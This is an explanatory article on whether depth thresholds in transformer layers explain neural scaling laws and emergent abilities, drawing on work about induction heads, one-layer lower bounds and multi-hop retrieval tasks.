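# Depth thresholds in transformers as an explanation of scaling laws and emergent abilities

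## Transformer layers, scaling laws and emergent abilities

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost every large language model, processes text in a fixed number of successive stages called layers. Some tasks have a depth threshold, the minimum number of layers a transformer of reasonable width needs to do the task. Such thresholds might help explain scaling laws and emergent abilities. A scaling law is the smooth curve along which the average error in predicting text falls as models get larger. Emergent abilities are skills that seem to appear all at once when models reach a certain size. Whether depth thresholds explain either one depends on what a single layer can do.

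### What a layer does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. At the start, this vector encodes only the token and its position. The model then applies its layers one after another, and the number of layers is its depth. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

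Each layer usually has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the vector at each position. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and sends position i the weighted sum of the values. Positions whose keys match the query better therefore contribute more. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The second part is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

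Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one next-token prediction. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the pass.

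Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare attention layers to parallel stages of computation, which shows where the limit on depth comes from. A layer updates all positions at once, so it can use only what earlier layers have already computed. Take the text "The key is in the box. The box is in the cellar. So the key is in the", and suppose that earlier layers have already paired each object with its location. One attention layer can bring "box" to the final position, but it cannot also look up the location of "box", because it computes all its queries before any information moves. Retrieving "cellar" therefore requires another layer.

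The number of layers in a transformer limits how many hops it can follow, where a hop is one lookup in a chain and each answer is the key to the next lookup. Distance in the text doesn't matter, since attention reaches the first word of a long document as easily as the previous word. The limit is looser than one hop per layer, because different positions can work on different parts of the chain at the same time. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) puts the reach of L layers at 3^L hops, because the range can triple with each layer. If the vector at each position covers everything within r hops, two positions can match when their coverage overlaps, which can happen when they are up to 2r hops apart. The vector that attention then copies across covers a further r hops, for a total of 3r. Three layers therefore reach at most 27 hops and four reach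 at most 81, so the depth that a chain requires grows with the logarithm of its length.

The simplest threshold is between zero layers and one. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with zero layers cannot move information between positions, so it can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It cannot do any task that depends on an earlier token, however large its vectors are.

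The definition of a threshold specifies "reasonable width" because, if width could grow with the input, attention could gather the entire text at a single position and leave the rest of the task to the small network there, and depth would hardly matter. For some tasks, making up for limited depth this way takes enormous width. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied two such tasks, checking whether a string fits a pattern that a machine with finite memory can recognise (a "regular language") and deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for both. If depth stays fixed, width has to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length, assuming standard but unproven conjectures in complexity theory.

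### The scaling law

During training, a model assigns some probability to the token that in fact comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over a large body of text, and lower is better. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, give the usual form of the scaling law, which in slightly simpler notation is:

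L = c_N/N^a + c_D/D^b + L_0

Here L is the loss after training, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The constants c_N, c_D, a and b are positive, and researchers estimate them by fitting the formula to many training runs. L_0 is the irreducible loss, which remains for a model of any size because text is partly unpredictable. The N term is the error due to limited model size, and the D term is the error due to limited data. Both terms are power laws, so each doubling of N divides the N term by 2^a.

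Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants from 240 training runs, which they reconstructed from a figure in DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla models. (DeepMind's own estimates were off, partly because its fitting program had stopped too early.) Their result is:

L = 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658 + 1.8172

For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size term is 0.357 and the data term is 0.356, so the predicted loss is 2.530. Doubling the model to two billion parameters on the same data divides the size term by about 1.27, to 0.281, and lowers the loss by 3 percent, to 2.454. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rises from about 8.0 to 8.6 percent. Doubling again to four billion parameters lowers the loss by a further 0.060. The gains shrink steadily, with no abrupt change at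 any particular size.

This regularity lets a developer fit the formula to many small runs and forecast the loss of a large one before training it, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the Chinchilla data well when fitted to all of it, but predicts large runs from small ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens. The law is therefore an approximate summary of measurements, and an explanation of the law doesn't have to match the formula exactly.

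The Chinchilla formula measures a model's size by its number of parameters, N, and has no separate term for depth, although Liu and colleagues split the size term into one for width and one for depth. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) lists the shapes of the models behind the formula. One with 44 million parameters had 8 layers and a width of 512, while one with 16 billion had 47 layers and a width of 5,120. Because depth and width grew together, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement with size came from each.

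### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. As scale increases, performance stays near random guessing up to some critical size and then rises well above it. Their examples include three-digit addition and subtraction. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and the score jumped at 13 billion parameters.

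This looks odd next to the scaling law because the loss and the arithmetic score come from the same models. Someone who extrapolated the loss from one billion parameters to 13 billion would predict a somewhat lower loss but would have no reason to expect that the larger model could add.

The loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities change abruptly, because it is an average over an enormous variety of text, of which three-digit sums make up a tiny part. The abilities may also improve gradually and only seem to jump because of the scoring, for instance when a test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Researchers still dispute how much of emergence comes from such choices of measurement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the position that scoring or the mixing of different tasks partly explains many reported jumps, but that some jumps are real transitions.

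### The proposal

Depth thresholds could connect scaling laws and emergent abilities. Larger models usually have more layers. If a task requires a certain number of layers, every model with fewer will fail at it, however long it is trained, and the first model with enough layers may succeed. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Wei and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a task with many sequential steps might need a correspondingly deep model. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) argued that thresholds could explain emergence, based on a lookup task that requires a minimum number of layers. Thresholds could also explain the scaling law if the many small tasks involved in predicting text have thresholds spread over many depths. Each added layer would then make a few more tasks possible and reduce the loss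 slightly, and enough of these small reductions would look like a smooth curve.

This proposal contains three separate claims:

1. Some tasks have depth thresholds.
2. The jumps seen in real language models happen when a model crosses a depth threshold.
3. The smooth scaling law is the sum of many such crossings.

The other two claims can be true only if depth thresholds exist, but proving that thresholds exist doesn't establish either claim. For example, a theorem about a lookup task could be correct even if GPT-3's arithmetic improved for an unrelated reason.

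### Expressivity and learnability

Most theorems in this area concern expressivity, which is whether some setting of a model's weights does the task, rather than learnability, which is whether training finds such a setting. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss. This process isn't guaranteed to reach a solution, even one that a mathematician can construct by hand.

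If no setting of the weights lets a three-layer model do a task, training can't make it do the task, but a trained four-layer model may still fail even when a suitable setting exists. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of transformers with experiments and finds that predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that a task is easy. In one experiment, four-layer models of width 256 trained on lookup chains learned one-hop lookup on inputs of growing length, but failed at two and three hops. Five of the seven theories class all three versions as easy, although "easy" in these theories means that a transformer of some fixed size can do the task, and that size may be more than four layers.

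*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also notes that transformers can express multi-step composition surprisingly easily, but that experiments have repeatedly found it hard to learn by gradient methods. Training data matters too. The work on graph connectivity found that transformers learn a proper algorithm for that task only from the right examples.

The gap is sometimes small. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained models to recognise regular languages, the depth needed in training closely matched the depth their theory required. But a failed training run alone is weak evidence of a threshold. When Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, the models could not even fit their training examples. The researchers attribute this failure to difficulty in optimisation rather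 than to the limits on expressivity that several theories use to explain it.

### Evidence for and against each claim

The existence of thresholds is the easiest of the three claims to establish. It is enough to prove that no shallow model of modest width can do a task. Experiments show that the proof matters in practice if trained models fail below the predicted depth and succeed above it. *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (Chen and Zou, 2024) provides both kinds of evidence for a set of artificial tasks. One attention layer was enough for memorization, the reasoning task needed at least two, and a task that required generalizing from context appeared to need three. A shallow model of ordinary width that did one of the tasks supposedly impossible for it would count against the claim.

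Linking thresholds to the jumps in real models is harder, because most model families grow in depth and width together. A useful test compares models with similar parameter counts and different numbers of layers. If thresholds cause the jumps, an ability should depend on the number of layers, and extra width alone should not produce it. Differences in the ability between models with the same architecture, and therefore the same depth, would count against the claim. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences in Pythia, a family of research models. At the smaller sizes, some models learned a simple repetition task and others never did, although they differed only in the seed, the random starting point of training. Enough layers may be necessary for an ability without being sufficient, but then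 something other than depth determines when the ability appears. A model has the same number of layers throughout training, so an abrupt gain partway through cannot come from a new layer.

The claim about scaling laws needs the most evidence. Its defenders would have to show that the thresholds of the tasks hidden in ordinary text are distributed so that together they produce a power law, and that the loss on particular kinds of token drops when models pass particular depths. They would also have to explain what happens when depth stays fixed. A model with two layers cannot cross a threshold at three or ten, so if crossing thresholds were the only source of improvement, its loss should soon stop improving as it grows wider. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that transformers with only two layers, trained on short stretches of text, largely reproduce many of the earlier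 results on scaling laws. A smooth power law evidently does not require crossing depth thresholds, though such crossings might still contribute to the curve in deeper models.

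## Induction heads and the step from one layer to two

The best understood depth threshold lies between one layer and two, and it concerns the induction heads task, which is to continue a repeated pattern. If "b" came after "a" earlier in the text and the current token is "a" again, the model should predict "b". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the correct output at each position as the token right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if there is none. The rule is useful in ordinary text because names and phrases recur, and it works even for a surname that never appeared in the training data.

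### How two layers do the task

Take the string "a b c a", which the model should continue with "b". Two attention heads are enough, one in each layer. In the first layer, every position attends to the position just before it and copies the token it finds there:

| Position | Token | Predecessor copied in by the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | b |
| 4 | a | c |

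In the second layer, position 4 turns its own token, "a", into a query, while every position turns its copied predecessor into a key. Only position 2 has "a" as its predecessor, so nearly all the attention goes there. The value from position 2 encodes its own token, "b", so the model raises the probability of "b". Researchers call this pair of heads an induction head, though many use the name for the second head alone.

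A single layer cannot follow this method, because when it computes its attention scores, nothing at position 2 records that "a" came before it. A second method, finding the earlier "a" and then moving one place to the right, also takes two operations. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this second method in GPT-2, where one head copies the position number of the earlier "a" and a head in a later layer attends to the next position.

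*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) constructs a model's weights to prove that two layers suffice. The model has one head per layer, no small networks between the attention steps, and a width of 3S + 2 for a vocabulary of S symbols. It averages over what followed all earlier occurrences of the current symbol, so if "a" was followed by "b" twice and "c" once, "b" gets a probability of two thirds after "a". *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are still enough however many preceding tokens have to match.

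### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer must be very large to do the task. They define size as h × m × p, where h is the number of attention heads, m is the width and p is the number of bits of precision in each number. For sequences of n tokens, the size of a one-layer model must grow at least in proportion to n, even if the text contains only three different symbols. A two-layer model can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision proportional to log n, so the one-layer model has to be exponentially larger.

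The proof treats the transformer as a way of sending a message. Suppose Alice has a string of k bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. Only Alice can send messages. She has to send at least k bits, because otherwise two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would sometimes be wrong about a bit on which they differ.

Alice and Bob can turn this problem into an induction task. They write out Alice's bits in order, and Bob puts "?" before the bit he wants and "0" before each of the others. A final "?" ends the string. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the string is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". The correct prediction at the end is the token that came after the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants.

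Suppose that a one-layer transformer can make this prediction. The last token is always "?", so Alice knows the query each head will use. Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions, and Alice can compute her positions' contribution without seeing Bob's symbols. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average over her positions (m numbers) and the total weight behind it (one number). Bob adds the contribution of his own positions and computes the answer. The message takes about h × m × p bits, up to a constant factor, and it must contain at least k bits, where k = (n − 1)/2. So h × m × p must grow in proportion to n. The argument fails for two layers because, after the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's positions can depend on the symbol Bob put in front of it, so Alice can no longer compute her part alone.

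This definition of size excludes whatever the model computes after attention. The theorem allows any function there, so enlarging the small network at each position cannot help a one-layer model avoid the lower bound. The definition does include precision, although *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) cites newer lower bounds for one-layer models that hold on some tasks even with unlimited precision.

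The theorem describes how the required model size grows with the length of the text. It shows that any fixed one-layer model fails once the text is long enough, but it doesn't settle what a particular model can do at a given length. The one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads, a width of 768 and a context of 8,192 tokens. Heads times width is 9,216, which exceeds the context length even before multiplying by precision. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a solution in those models, and experiments have to explain why training didn't produce one.

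### The experiments of 2022

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 language models at many points during training. The smallest had one layer and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. For each model they compared the loss at the 50th token of a text with the loss at the 500th. They used the difference to measure in-context learning, by which they meant how much the model gains from the extra context.

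In the models with two or more layers, this difference was below 0.15 early in training. It then rose to about 0.4 within a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss, which otherwise fell smoothly, showed a small bump. One-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump in their loss, and gained little from extra context.

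One-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about the cause. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head uses a mixture of the keys at neighbouring positions:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. In "a b c a", the key at position 2 now already contains information about the "a" before it, so a single layer can do the search. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. Ordinary one-layer models had evidently lacked only the first step of the mechanism. This is good evidence that the threshold matters in trained models as well as in theory.

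The same researchers proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but they had strong evidence only for small ones. Removing the induction heads from small models without the per-position networks eliminated almost all in-context learning by their measure. They described their evidence for large models as mostly correlational.

Later work has weakened that proposal. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured few-shot accuracy, or how well a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Accuracy depended mainly on another group, function vector heads, which encode the task that the examples illustrate. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as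 disabling random heads, as long as the strongest function vector heads stayed in place.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion parameters but ignored its loss at every position where an induction head could have copied the right token, which was 31.7 percent of positions. After 5,000 steps the model could continue a repeated random string only 13.3 percent of the time, against 93.7 percent for a normally trained model, and the abrupt change never occurred. The model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 22.1 percent by the end of training, compared with 15.1 percent for the normal model. The sudden transition reported in 2022 was therefore mainly a change in copying ability, and few-shot learning can develop without it.

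### A sudden change at fixed depth

The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers, and nearly all language models released since then have more than two, so enlarging them doesn't cross the threshold between one layer and two. The extra layers also add little to the gain from context, which was about 0.4 in both a two-layer model and the 40-layer model. The abrupt change that researchers observe happens while a single model trains, at fixed depth.

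Depth also seems to have little effect on when the change comes. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compared 35 models with between 2 and 32 layers and between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. They could predict when induction heads begin to form from two training settings:

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here U is the number of updates to the weights, B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The Pythia models were trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, so by the formula, the change should start after roughly 400 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads at around step 1,000 of 143,000, though they examined only eight checkpoints per model. Aoyama and colleagues also tried adding model size to the formula and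 found that it had no detectable effect (p = 0.966).

The training data can also prevent induction heads from forming, even in a model with enough layers. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer models on artificial text and controlled how often tokens recurred and how reliably the same continuation followed them. When one token in ten was a repeat, induction heads formed if the same continuation followed at least 30 percent of the time, but not if it followed only 10 or 20 percent of the time.

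*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel et al., 2025) explains why a long delay might end in a sudden gain. It studies a simplified two-layer model that has to find an item's label among N item-label pairs. Only three adjustable numbers matter. One makes each label attend to the item before it (the first head), one makes the query search for the matching item (the second head), and one makes the model output what the search returns. Training strengthens them in reverse order. The output develops first, because even an unfocused average of the context contains some trace of the right answer. The search develops slowly, because the first head still provides only a faint signal. Once the search works, the first head receives a strong training signal and improves quickly. The total training time grows with the square of N.

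A sudden jump can occur in a single layer. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed only the first half of the mechanism, copying the previous token, which one layer can do. In their Bayesian theory, the probability of an attention pattern depends on how well it fits the training data and how readily random weights would produce it. They compare a pattern that spreads attention evenly over the text with one that concentrates it on the previous token. With little data, the even pattern is more probable. As the data increase, the concentrated pattern eventually becomes more probable, and the favoured solution switches to it without intermediate steps.

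In their experiments, the switch came at about 300 training sequences, close to the prediction. When they used linear attention, which skips the step that turns scores into weights that add up to one, the copying pattern developed gradually in the same single layer. The abruptness therefore came from the form of the attention function, not the number of layers. The theory is only a partial account of language models, because it covers one head on an artificial task and describes how the outcome changes with the amount of training data, not how it changes during a single training run.

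An unusual batch of training text doesn't seem to trigger the change either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly across training, although the heads appeared abruptly. Samples from earlier or later in training worked just as well when substituted during the critical window.

A model with 32 layers is thus past the two-layer threshold from the start of training, but it forms induction heads only after hundreds of updates. The second layer makes induction heads possible, while the training data and settings determine whether and when they form. Depth thresholds can explain abilities that emerge between one large model and the next only if they lie much higher, among the dozens of layers these models have. Tasks that require a chain of several lookups are the obvious candidates for such thresholds.

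## The retrieval problem and the proposal that layer count explains emergence

Tiberiu Muşat, a researcher at ETH Zurich, built a lookup task from such a chain and called it the retrieval problem. The task is the basis for his November 2024 proposal about emergence, which he published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

### The task

The retrieval problem extends the induction heads task from one hop to a chain of D hops. One of Muşat's formats uses statements about who lives with whom. A short question in this format would be "Ana lives in Oslo. Ben lives with Ana. Cleo lives with Ben. Where does Cleo live?" Answering it takes three hops (Cleo to Ben, Ben to Ana, Ana to Oslo), so D = 3.

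In the general form, the text contains the pairs x_0 x_1, x_1 x_2 and so on up to x_(D−1) x_D. It ends with x_0, and the model has to output x_D. With D = 1, this is the ordinary induction heads task. Muşat's test questions mix several chains, because with only one chain a model could answer "Oslo" just by picking the only city in the text.

Muşat also defines a conditional version, in which one lookup can depend on several earlier results. Suppose the text states that Alex is an engineer, that engineers live with their mothers, and where various people live. To find Alex's home, a model needs both Alex's profession and the name of Alex's mother.

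### The lower bound on layers

Muşat derives a minimum number of layers by tracking which information can reach which position. The proof rests on two assumptions:

1. A position can attend to another position only if the two already share some information. For example, they may contain the same token or belong to the same pair.
2. A position that attends to another receives all the information there.

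The second assumption overstates the model's capacity, since a real vector can hold only a limited amount of information. The first restricts what the model can do, which Muşat justifies by pointing out that the tokens and positions are random, so the information at one position doesn't help locate anything else. However, an attention head can also spread its attention evenly over the whole text without any match, which is how a very wide model could avoid the need for depth. The bound therefore describes a simplified form of attention and applies only to models too narrow to use this method. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's theorem about one-layer models and induction heads doesn't need such an assumption.

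The proof orders the positions as the chain visits them: the final x_0, the earlier x_0, the x_1 beside it, the other x_1, and so on until x_D. Each position shares one piece of information with the next, either a token or a place in the same pair. Before the first layer, a position holds two consecutive pieces. In each layer it can merge its run of pieces with overlapping runs on both sides, so the run roughly triples in length, as in the graph connectivity result. After t layers, the longest possible run has 3^t + 1 pieces, which gives 4, 10 and 28 for the first three layers.

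The last position starts with x_0, which is the first piece, and needs x_D, which is piece number 2D + 1. It can't have both if the longest possible run is shorter than that:

3^t + 1 < 2D + 1, which is the same as t < log_3(2D)

So fewer than log_3(2D) layers cannot be enough. The table applies this to three chain lengths.

| Hops (D) | Pieces needed (2D + 1) | log_3(2D) | Minimum layers by the bound |
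|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 2.10 | 3 |
| 14 | 29 | 3.03 | 4 |

Five and 14 hops are both just past a threshold. Five hops require 11 pieces and two layers can collect only 10, while 14 hops require 29 and three layers can collect only 28.

The bound is too low at D = 1, where it permits a single layer. Muşat's assumptions rule that out, because in "a b a" the last "a" shares nothing with "b" until after the first layer. The error arises because the proof allows every run to grow in both directions, but the last position is at one end of the chain, so its run can grow in only one.

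Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) corrected this in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*. Their rules resemble Muşat's but add that a position can attend only to earlier positions, so the order of the facts matters. With L layers, a model can always follow 2^(L−1) − 1 hops, and with the most favourable order it can follow (3^(L−1) − 1)/2. The minimum number of layers under the second formula is always one more than Muşat's. It is two for one hop, four for five hops and five for 14.

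By these formulas, a three-layer model can follow three hops in any order and four hops in some orders. For example, four hops might use the facts x_0 x_1, x_1 x_2, x_2 x_3 and x_3 x_4. The first layer links the two tokens within each fact. In the second layer, the last position copies the first fact, and the position of the third fact copies the second and fourth. In the third layer, the last position finds x_1 at the position of the third fact and copies everything from there, including x_4. This works only if the third fact comes after the second and fourth in the text, which happens in a third of random orders.

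Tian and colleagues tested the prediction by training three-layer transformers and evaluating them on pairs absent from the training data. The models were perfect at three hops, 46.1 percent accurate at four and 25.1 percent at five. At four hops they got about 90 percent right when the facts came in a favourable order and about 20 percent otherwise. This is good evidence that the threshold is real in small models, since only the theory predicts that the order of the facts would matter. Tian and colleagues concentrated on three layers because deeper models, with their longer chains, were much harder to train.

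### Training with and without intermediate targets

Muşat's training experiments used a simplified version of the task. Random vectors of four numbers replaced words, and every input contained four chains. The models also output vectors, and the loss was the mean squared error. Each model had eight attention heads per layer and a width of 128.

Muşat compared two training formats. In the first, the model had to output every item on the chain, from x_1 to x_D. He calls this an implicit curriculum, because the early items are easier and the model can learn them first. In the second, the model had to output only x_D. He trained 64 models for each format, eight at each depth from one to eight layers.

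All 64 models without intermediate targets failed, although their chains had only three hops. Muşat's bound allows two layers for three hops, and Tian and colleagues' formulas allow three, so most of the models had more layers than they needed. All 64 ended with an error above 0.7. A model that always output the average of the four possible answers would have an error of about 0.75, so these models had learned almost nothing about which answer belonged to which chain.

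The models with intermediate targets did learn, on longer chains of five hops. Items further along the chain needed more layers, as a depth threshold predicts. In every run the error fell first for x_1, then for x_2, and so on.

Together, the two sets of runs show that depth and training both mattered. Eight layers did not help without suitable targets. With suitable targets, the number of layers limited how far along the chain a model could get. If researchers had trained only on final answers, they might have concluded that three hops require more than eight layers.

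The failures likely occur because getting the first hop right doesn't improve the final answer until the other hops work too, so training gets hardly any signal. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove something close to this in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, for a related task that alternates between facts in the prompt and facts the model learns in training. For instance, if the prompt states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, the model has to know that quarterbacks play football to work out when John plays.

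A transformer with log_2(k) + 1 layers can perform k rounds of such lookups when k is a power of two, so four layers are enough for eight rounds. But if the training data contain only full-length chains, the number of examples or the amount of computation has to grow exponentially with k. This lower bound applies to algorithms that learn from approximate averages over the data, a standard stand-in for gradient descent. Training avoids this exponential growth when the data also include shorter chains, whether the chains are ordered by difficulty or mixed together.

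*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* points out that most results of this kind show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, not that any particular function is. It also cites a newer proof that in-context composition is hard to learn by gradient descent, and that proof covers Muşat's setting more directly.

Easier examples may help less in practice than in Wang and colleagues' theory. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models with the GPT-2 architecture to answer multi-hop questions about people without writing out the steps. When training used only full-length questions, the amount of data required grew exponentially with the number of hops. Starting with two-hop questions and gradually adding longer ones reduced that amount considerably, but it still rose with each hop.

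To see how attention heads develop during training, Muşat also trained a 24-layer model with one head per layer on four-hop chains, with intermediate targets, and saved a copy every 80 steps. An induction head formed first, and further heads then formed one by one, extending the chain the model could follow. Since the depth never changed, the order in which the heads formed came from the training.

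His later work has focused on such training effects. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained three-layer models with one head per layer on a single lookup. The lookup requires two heads, which any two of the three layers can supply, so three different circuits are possible. The starting weights determined which circuit the model learned, and in some cases a small change in those weights was enough to change which circuit it learned.

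They also prove that memorised facts can delay in-context lookup, because a model that has already memorised the usual answer gains little from looking it up. Suppose that 10 percent of tokens are too rare to memorise, and that common tokens appear with a different partner from their usual one 10 percent of the time. Once a two-layer model has memorised the usual partners, the training signal for lookup falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of its former strength. Two models with the same number of layers could therefore learn lookup at very different times if their data differed.

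### From the bound to emergence

Muşat argues that tasks that require a minimum number of layers offer "a possible explanation" of emergent abilities, because larger models usually have more layers. He also uses this idea to argue against the view that emergence is a "mirage" caused by how researchers score tests.

To test whether large language models can do retrieval, he wrote 500 random questions in each of five formats. One used equations such as "b = a", one used the "lives with" statements, and one described fictional kingdoms with their beliefs, foods and minerals. The other two were conditional and used mathematical functions and family relationships. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. They were almost perfect on the equations up to five hops and did well on the other formats.

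These results show that large models learn to follow chains of lookups from ordinary training. They don't show a threshold, however, because five hops require only three layers by Muşat's bound and at most four by Tian and colleagues' formulas, and any large language model has more than that. Evidence for the explanation would have to come from comparing models that have enough layers for the task with models that have too few.

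The bound also grows far too slowly to separate one large model from another. With 12 layers, as in the smallest GPT-2, 2D can be as high as 3^12 = 531,441, so the bound permits chains of up to 265,720 hops. Tian and colleagues' more careful formulas allow between 2,047 and 88,573 hops for 12 layers, depending on the order of the facts. Nobody has proposed that three-digit addition, or any other ability usually listed as emergent, involves a chain nearly that long.

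A much longer text would not get around the problem either. A chain of D hops takes at least 2D + 1 tokens to write down, so a text of one million tokens has room for just under 500,000 hops. Muşat's bound gives a minimum of 13 layers for a chain of that length. Under Tian and colleagues' rules, 20 layers are enough even if the facts come in the worst order. If a developer enlarged a model from 32 layers to 40 and a new ability appeared, the bound could explain it only if the task involved more than 926 trillion hops.

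The explanation therefore fails for large models if they use their layers as efficiently as the bound allows.

### How many layers a hop really takes

The best reply is that trained models use their layers much less efficiently than the bound allows. Muşat expected the number of layers needed in practice to exceed his bound, which ignores limited width, the restriction of attention to earlier positions, and the difficulties of training. If each hop took three layers, for example, a chain of 12 hops would need 36. A 32-layer model would then fail and a 40-layer model could succeed, which would put the threshold in the range the proposal requires.

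Muşat's own models give this reply modest support. He trained three models with 12 layers and one head per layer on three-hop chains, again with intermediate targets, and worked out by hand which heads did the task. Most did nothing useful. To check his reading, he replaced the attention pattern of every useful head with an idealised one that attended only where he expected, and replaced the patterns of the rest with trivial ones. The error rose from below 0.01 but stayed under 0.05. When he also disabled any one of the useful heads, the error rose to between 0.17 and 0.89. (The exception was the first useful head, which links the two tokens in each pair. Without it the error stayed below 0.1.)

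All three models used four heads in four different layers, although his bound gives a minimum of two layers and a more efficient circuit could use three. The circuits had little in common apart from the first head. In the 24-layer model, the circuit for four hops used layers 14, 21, 22, 23 and 24. These models used about one layer per hop, plus one to link the pairs.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) found a similar rate in a model trained to find paths through tree diagrams. The model worked backwards from the goal, one level per layer. At that rate, the number of hops grows in proportion to depth rather than exponentially, so a 12-layer model would manage about a dozen.

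Larger language models may use still more layers. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) examined a language model that had learned to solve multi-step problems without writing the steps down, and checked at each layer whether the intermediate results could be read off. The second step's result began to show clearly only at layer 20 in three-step problems and layer 23 in four-step problems. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studied a transformer trained on chains of variable assignments and traced the first hop mainly to heads in layers 6 and 7. Some of the layers before the first hop presumably do other work, such as recognising what the text is about, which leaves fewer for the chain itself.

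In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) conclude from studies like these that the number of reasoning steps a model can do without writing them out grows linearly with its number of layers. They describe a five-step task in which some intermediate results appeared inside the model but the final one did not, because the model ran out of layers. Many trained models may well follow this linear pattern, but the theorems the survey cites don't show that linear growth is a limit. One of them is Merrill and Sabharwal's result that logarithmic depth is enough for graph connectivity.

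The difficulty with this reply is that nothing pushes a model with spare layers to use fewer of them. A 24-layer model may spread four hops over five layers, but that doesn't mean a shallower model couldn't do the same task. Muşat noticed that two of the useful layers in one of his 12-layer models could have been combined. Models do use layers more efficiently when they have few. *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024) found that a four-layer model solved four-hop problems by doing two lookups in parallel in its second layer. The model that searched trees also worked on several parts of a path at once when the path was longer than its layers allowed. Counting the layers that a circuit occupies therefore overestimates the number it needs.

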